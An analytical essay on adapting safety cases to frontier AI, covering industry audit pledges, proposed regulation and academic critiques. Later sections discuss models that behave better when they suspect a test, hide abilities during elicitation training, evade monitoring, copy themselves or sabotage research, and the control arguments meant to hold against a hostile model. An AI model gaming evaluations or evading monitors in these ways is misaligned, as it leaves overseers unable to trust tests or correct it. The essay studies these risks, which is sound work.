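Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed that each company would set up an in-house safety team and appoint an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

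An auditor who works for several developers could compare their methods, which an in-house reviewer cannot do. But the companies hire the auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no set deadline. None of the published commitments requires a company to write a safety case or allows an auditor to stop a release. The Nimrod's independent adviser also had a formal role, so the value of the new auditors will depend on whether they read the evidence and can act on what they find.

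Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the government be able to block a model's release, training or use within the company if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions (Amodei, quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation based on five principles, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies.

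Developers would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. A safety case written only for the public release would come too late for some risks, because a model can do harm before then, for example if someone steals it or it sabotages the company's own research.

The proposal still needs a definition of "unacceptable". In October 2026 TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential Anthropic draft that Politico had obtained. Under the draft, the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds set how severe the harm must be, but a regulator would also need to know how likely it must be. Almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so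 which models the government could block would depend heavily on whether the limit was one in a hundred or one in a million.

Amodei argues that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single careless company could endanger the public. Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. This shows that a developer can hold itself back, but under the present arrangements Anthropic could also have gone ahead.

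Congress has not passed such a law. The Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, have made AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

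## Whether the earlier adaptations justify the one for frontier AI

The best-developed criticism of the argument from precedent comes from researchers who think frontier AI needs safety cases. In a March 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without enough of the method.

### The argument, step by step

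Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the argument in four parts, roughly as follows:

- Fact: industries in which a failure can kill people have used safety cases.
- Premise: those industries have techniques that people can usefully transfer to frontier AI.
- Conclusion: developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.
- Condition: if nobody transfers any relevant technique, the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

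As written, the condition does little to weaken the argument. One relevant technique satisfies it, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that every paper they surveyed draws on safety engineering in some form. Goemans and colleagues, for example, use an established notation and recommend standard methods of hazard analysis.

Feakins and colleagues probably have a stronger condition in mind, that AI researchers must transfer the techniques that make safety cases work. But nobody knows which techniques those are, because the evidence that safety cases work at all is thin. In 2021, Ibrahim Habli, one of Feakins's two co-authors, warned with colleagues that without better evidence, the people who promote safety cases risked "a crisis of legitimacy".

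The argument's first premise has the same problem. Feakins and colleagues say the founding AI papers rely on other industries having used safety cases successfully, but the passages they quote mention only that those industries used them. Evidence that the safety cases worked would support the conclusion much better, but it is much harder to establish.

Even if the fact and the premise are true, they do not show that developers should use safety cases. The argument also needs a comparison with the alternatives, because a technique can transfer well and still be a worse use of money than more testing. If the argument from precedent fails, developers might still have good reasons to write safety cases, such as putting the burden of proof on the company that knows most about the model.

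### Starting too late

Feakins and colleagues' most serious criticism is that AI researchers treat a safety case as something to write when a model is ready for release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one part of that work. A developer that trains a model, tests it and finds nothing wrong has done only the last part. They would want the case to cover earlier decisions, such as which material on biological weapons to remove from the training data.

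The AI papers cover more of a model's life cycle than this suggests. Clymer and colleagues count a developer's internal use of a model as deployment, for instance when the developer uses it to automate its own research. Their inability argument has to show that the model will remain unable to cause a catastrophe as it learns or people modify it. Goemans and colleagues expect safety cases for more capable models to also inform decisions about whether to start or continue training.

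These replies deal better with what happens after training than with training itself. The cyber template includes no evidence about what the developer did during training to stop the model from learning to attack computers.

Such evidence would be weaker for an AI model than for an engine. An engineer who thickens a fan blade can calculate how well it will withstand a bird strike, but a developer who removes documents about pathogens from the training data has no way to calculate what the model will infer from the remaining data. The evidence would still be useful because it does not depend on how the model behaves in a test. The criticism is fair, and developers could answer it by starting their safety cases earlier, as the FDA advises pump makers to do.

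### A claim without an argument

Feakins and colleagues point out that the cyber template puts evidence directly beneath its claim about novel attacks, with no argument to connect the two. The evidence is the developer's plans for monitoring, revision and emergency shutdown.

Goemans and colleagues explain in their text why they chose this evidence. Buhl and colleagues note that writers on safety cases use the word "argument" in several ways. If the only problem were a box missing from a diagram, it would be easy to fix.

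But the box would have to contain something like "the developer will notice any novel attack and stop it before it does unacceptable harm". Goemans and colleagues themselves note that this may not hold, because the harm might come faster than anyone can respond. Suppose it takes a week to identify a new kind of attack, and attackers need two days to shut down a power grid (the figures are invented). The developer could follow every procedure perfectly and the claim would still be false. So the problem Feakins and colleagues found goes beyond notation, because the layout makes it easy to overlook the step a reviewer most needs to question.

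### Fixed standards

Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards", or clear-cut requirements, as far as possible. One of their examples is a rule that a navigation system must estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles, with a stated reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals in order to avoid rigid rules.

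Clymer and colleagues want each safety rule to come with the argument that justifies it. Their example is Anthropic's policy of protecting a model's weights more strictly once the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. The reasoning is that a model is probably safe if it cannot do this, or if the developer secures its weights and monitors what it does on the company's servers. If researchers later found that models could evade the monitoring, it would be clear which rule to change.

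Older industries also combine goals with fixed requirements. Britain's nuclear regulator has numerical targets as well as ALARP, and Feakins and colleagues themselves suggest that AI could use something like Safety Integrity Levels, industry grades for how much a safety measure must reduce a risk. The disagreement is therefore about when to fix the rules. It is probably too early to fix many of them for frontier AI, since Anthropic's own policy went through five versions in six months.

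### Risk cases

Clymer and colleagues want reviewers to read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues also object to this, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and that they were originally designed to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

Their second point weakens the first. The ministry rejected a replacement for the safety case, whereas Clymer and colleagues propose adding a risk case written by different people, so the ministry's decision is only weak evidence against their proposal. They compare their version to the FDA's advisory committees, in which outside experts discuss a product, often with the public taking part, and then vote. They want regulators to pay for the critics' work so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

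Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two pioneers of the method, favour a similar approach. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* recommends "counter-cases" that argue for the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to record every serious doubt in the safety case, and to refute it or accept it as a remaining risk before they finish. Feakins and colleagues are right that Clymer and colleagues give few details of how a risk case would work. But the idea addresses confirmation bias directly, and a regulator could work out the details in a trial.

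### The national security case

The last charge concerns a proposal in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Ortega wants American law to require a company to make a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. The company would argue, for example, that the model does not create an unacceptable risk of a large cyberattack.

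Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the safety case. A company would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could investigate and order changes. Suppose the company claims that its model cannot raise a beginner to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and then a hobbyist publishes a tool that doubles the model's score on hacking exercises. The company would have to report this even though nobody has attacked anything. The proposal resembles the safety performance indicators in UL 4600, but adds a legal duty to report violations. But a company with vague claims would have fewer incidents to report, so the agency would need the power to reject a vague case.

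Feakins and colleagues say that this idea would surprise safety engineers, because safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. They support this with two quotations from the 2017 paper by Alexander and colleagues, about "practical challenges" and "significant differences". They do not mention its conclusion that the differences "do not appear to be insurmountable". The quotations alone make the paper look like a warning against security cases, but Alexander and colleagues were cautiously in favour of them.

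Alexander and colleagues also discussed a different problem, how to protect a system from attackers, whereas Ortega wants to protect a country from what a system might do or help people do. Bloomfield and Rushby say that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. By that definition, Ortega's national security case is mostly a safety case. In any case, engineers had already combined safety and security in the SafSec project on British military avionics.

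Ortega's proposal relies on its own argument from precedent, a weakness that Feakins and colleagues do not raise. Ortega treats the incident rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens as templates for frontier AI because all four could kill thousands of people. The similar danger is a good reason to want strict rules, but it does not show that the same rules will work. A nuclear operator can usually tell that a pipe has leaked, whereas an AI developer may not find out that someone has discovered a new way to misuse its model.

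The two strongest of the five charges, about starting late and about the missing argument, describe faults that developers could correct. None of the five shows that frontier AI is unsuitable for a safety case.

### Between acceptance and rejection

Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case, whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim they address two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. For each, they call for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Covering all three stages corrects the late start they complain about. The sketch's evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular model, so it does not show that a developer could complete such a case.

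Habli had already proposed a broader structure with six colleagues in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), where "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They propose balancing safety against other values such as fairness, integrating technical and social questions, and grounding the argument in established safety practice. They include the kind of argument that AI researchers have developed about general-purpose models as one part of a larger case for a whole system, such as a hospital's diagnostic service.

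They describe the AI researchers' work as "upstream", because it examines a model before anyone has decided where to use it. "Downstream" work examines a product in a particular setting. An upstream case might show that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons, but not whether it sometimes invents a drug dose. A hospital that uses the model would have to address that risk in its own case. England already divides responsibility for health software between the manufacturer and the hospital in this way.

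The division works less well for deliberate misuse. The BIG Argument points out that a model's information about a pathogen can lead to harm only if someone has the intention and resources to use it that way, and concludes that a safety argument has to consider the society around the model. This is true, but no organisation runs that larger system, so none can write a safety case for it. A hospital can train its staff and control its wards, but an AI developer can only limit what its model will do for strangers, so its safety case has to depend mostly on the upstream argument.

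Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic about whether anyone can yet complete such an argument. They divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system must do there.
3. Find the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
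7. Verify that the finished system meets the safety requirements.
8. Write the assurance case that brings the results together.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification in step 7. The mistakes came in earlier steps, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not properly handled the failure of a single sensor.

AI developers struggle with almost every step on the list. A general-purpose model has no single application, which makes the first five steps difficult. It also learns its behaviour from data, so nobody understands its workings well enough to do steps 6 and 7 in the usual way. Developers are left with black-box tests, which in Bloomfield and Rushby's view "deliver very low confidence".

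They recommend taking some representative applications through all eight steps. They also want developers to rely more on "guards", simpler components that check what the main system does. For example, if a model proposes valve settings for a chemical plant, a guard could block any setting that would raise the pressure above a fixed limit. Engineers can verify the guard without understanding the model.

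This is a good solution for the chemical plant but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because no gauge can measure whether an answer would help a terrorist. The guard would probably have to be another AI model, and the developer would need to show that the guard was reliable too.

### Doubts about incentives

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticises the approach for a different reason. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make it harder for people to form accurate beliefs, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism resembles their own complaint about how AI researchers use the method.

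That is a reasonable defence of good safety cases, but a company that needs to release a model to earn money has a reason to write a bad one. Haddon-Cave found that even a military safety case, with no product launch at stake, could start from the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

Some sceptics doubt that a company would act on a safety case even if its staff wrote it honestly. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, and after its best tests it still sees a 4% chance that a model would cause one without safeguards (the figures are invented). The company would need to show that its safeguards would work in at least 95% of those cases, possibly against a model that is better at finding loopholes than the safeguards' designers. It would also need to show that no foreign intelligence agency could steal the model. This might take years, and by then the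 company could have lost its place among the leading developers. Its leaders might sincerely believe that the world would be worse off if less careful rivals took over, and so release the model without an adequate case.

If companies would release a model even without a complete safety case, then some research on safety cases is less useful than it looks, because a test that could only help to complete the case would make no difference. A test might still persuade a board or a government to act if it produced clear evidence of danger.

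This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary safety cases, but not to the method itself. A nuclear operator also loses money while its reactor is off, yet it writes an adequate safety case because it may not run the reactor without one. A safety engineer from an older industry would therefore look beyond the contents of an AI company's safety case and ask who can stop a release, what evidence they need to see first, and what happens to an employee who objects when a competitor is about to launch.

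### A product with no fixed use

A safety case argues that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, but people use the same AI model to write poems, run software and plan experiments. Self-driving companies faced a milder version of this problem, because a car may meet almost anything on a public road. They dealt with it by limiting each vehicle to its operational design domain.

AI developers can copy part of this answer by restricting who has access to a model, which tools it may use and how long it may work unsupervised. But a model often can't determine whether a request falls outside its permitted uses, whereas a car can check whether it has reached the edge of its map. For example, a student and an attacker may ask the same question about a weakness in a program.

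Developers making an inability argument do not need to define the model's use, because they argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for frontier AI to rely on such arguments, but not in the long run. As models become more capable, developers will have to base their arguments on particular uses and safeguards.

Another technique from nuclear engineering might also help. Engineers cannot analyse every possible earthquake or flood, so they choose the worst credible ones and design the plant to survive them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar approach for AI, but warn that it may be hard to list enough events to cover the possibilities. Unlike floods, which engineers can rank by height, the ways people might misuse a model cannot be ranked on a single scale.

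### No baseline for catastrophe

Developers of self-driving cars can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, and pump makers can compare a new pump with an old one. No similar figure exists for catastrophes caused by AI. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case could rest on comparison with other systems, so a developer might argue that its new model is no more dangerous than the last one. The FDA's experience with pumps shows the danger of this approach, because small increases in risk can add up over several generations. The approach suits AI even less well, because developers deliberately make each new model more capable than the last.

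Nuclear power is a closer precedent, since its regulators also had to decide how much risk of a rare disaster was acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as a social and political question that depends partly on who bears the risk and who benefits. They note that Britain's approach followed a public inquiry into nuclear safety. A government could hold a similar inquiry into AI without waiting for better tests.

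Using the resulting limit would be harder. Engineers can estimate the chance of many reactor accidents from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates to combine.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it, however small, is an infinite risk. They suggest using ALARP instead. But if the possible loss is infinite, no cost of avoiding it is grossly disproportionate, not even the cost of never releasing the model. ALARP can help only if someone first decides how small a chance of catastrophe is tolerable, or gives the harm a finite value.

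### Little operating history

British engineers had years of experience with reactors before they developed much of the theory behind safety cases. A frontier model may be on the market for only a few months before another replaces it.

This matters less than it seems for common failures. If a model has a million conversations a day and gives dangerous instructions in one out of every million, someone looking for the failure should find it within days. An equally rare fault in a fleet of cars would take much longer to find.

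A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a model is safe, because even a model with a 1% chance of causing one that year has a 99% chance of finishing with a clean record. Self-driving companies have a similar problem with rare fatal crashes, and they respond by starting with small fleets and watching for events that tend to come before a crash. AI developers can do the same by releasing a model to a few users first and tracking, for instance, how often it tries to get around a restriction. This approach carries over well as long as the developer can withdraw the model, but it does not help after someone has published or stolen the weights.

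### A system that may recognise a test

Unlike a reactor, an AI model might behave better when its inputs look like a test, which would make good test results weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. Some recent models have produced outputs that express suspicion of being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it believed every trial was real, 100 trials would have a 63% chance of revealing the problem. If it suspected a test in 95 of them, the chance would fall to about 5%. More trials would help, unless the model recognised every one as a test.

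In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Investigators could catch this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers can also study how a model behaves in real use, but they cannot safely wait to see whether it will misuse a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Investigators could also search Volkswagen's code for the rules that people had written. Nobody writes such rules into an AI model, and researchers cannot yet reliably tell from its internal workings why it behaves as it does.

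Developers can partly check whether a model is hiding an ability by training it on examples of people performing the task well. If it is, its score should rise sharply. Goemans and colleagues think a model could not easily resist this training unless its abilities had jumped suddenly, although they note that the training could fail if the examples are poorly suited to the model. Clymer and colleagues add that a very advanced model might resist the training deliberately.

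However, this technique measures only ability. A developer that relies on a model's good behaviour also has to show how the model would act when nothing indicates that it is being monitored, and none of the earlier fields had to show that about a machine. Security engineers come closest, because they assume that an attacker will do whatever the tests missed. A developer can similarly make a control argument, which holds that its safeguards would work even if the model were hostile. This argument fails if the model becomes able to defeat the safeguards.

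### Permission, the name and trust

People who argue about precedent often run together three questions, which have different answers.

Frontier AI developers are free to adapt the safety case method, since no authority owns it and the people who adapted it before changed a great deal. The FDA tied it to a comparison with older pumps, and UL 4600 lets companies define acceptable risk for themselves. Someone who objects that AI researchers have altered the method would have to object to these changes too.

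Another question is whether the result deserves to be called a safety case. The cyber template has the structured argument that the usual definition requires, but it covers only one kind of harm, and Goemans and colleagues present it as only one component of a future safety case. Starting early is good practice but not part of the definition, so a case that starts at deployment can meet the definition and still be a poor example. Habli and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that safety engineers disagree about how to interpret the term. The name still affects readers, though, because a minister who hears that a model "has a safety case" may assume that a regulator could have rejected it, as with a nuclear reactor.

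Trust in a system has to come from the evidence in its safety case, and from reviewers who are able and willing to find fault with that evidence. The Nimrod's safety case had the name and the official signatures, but it was worthless as a reason to fly the aircraft.

How much trust a safety case must earn also depends on the decision it supports. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could recover from it. Suppose a company has a careful but incomplete safety case that its model cannot help attackers. The company might reasonably rely on that case to give 1,000 vetted researchers access to the model, because it could cut them off if something went wrong. The same case would not justify publishing the weights, because the company could never get them back.
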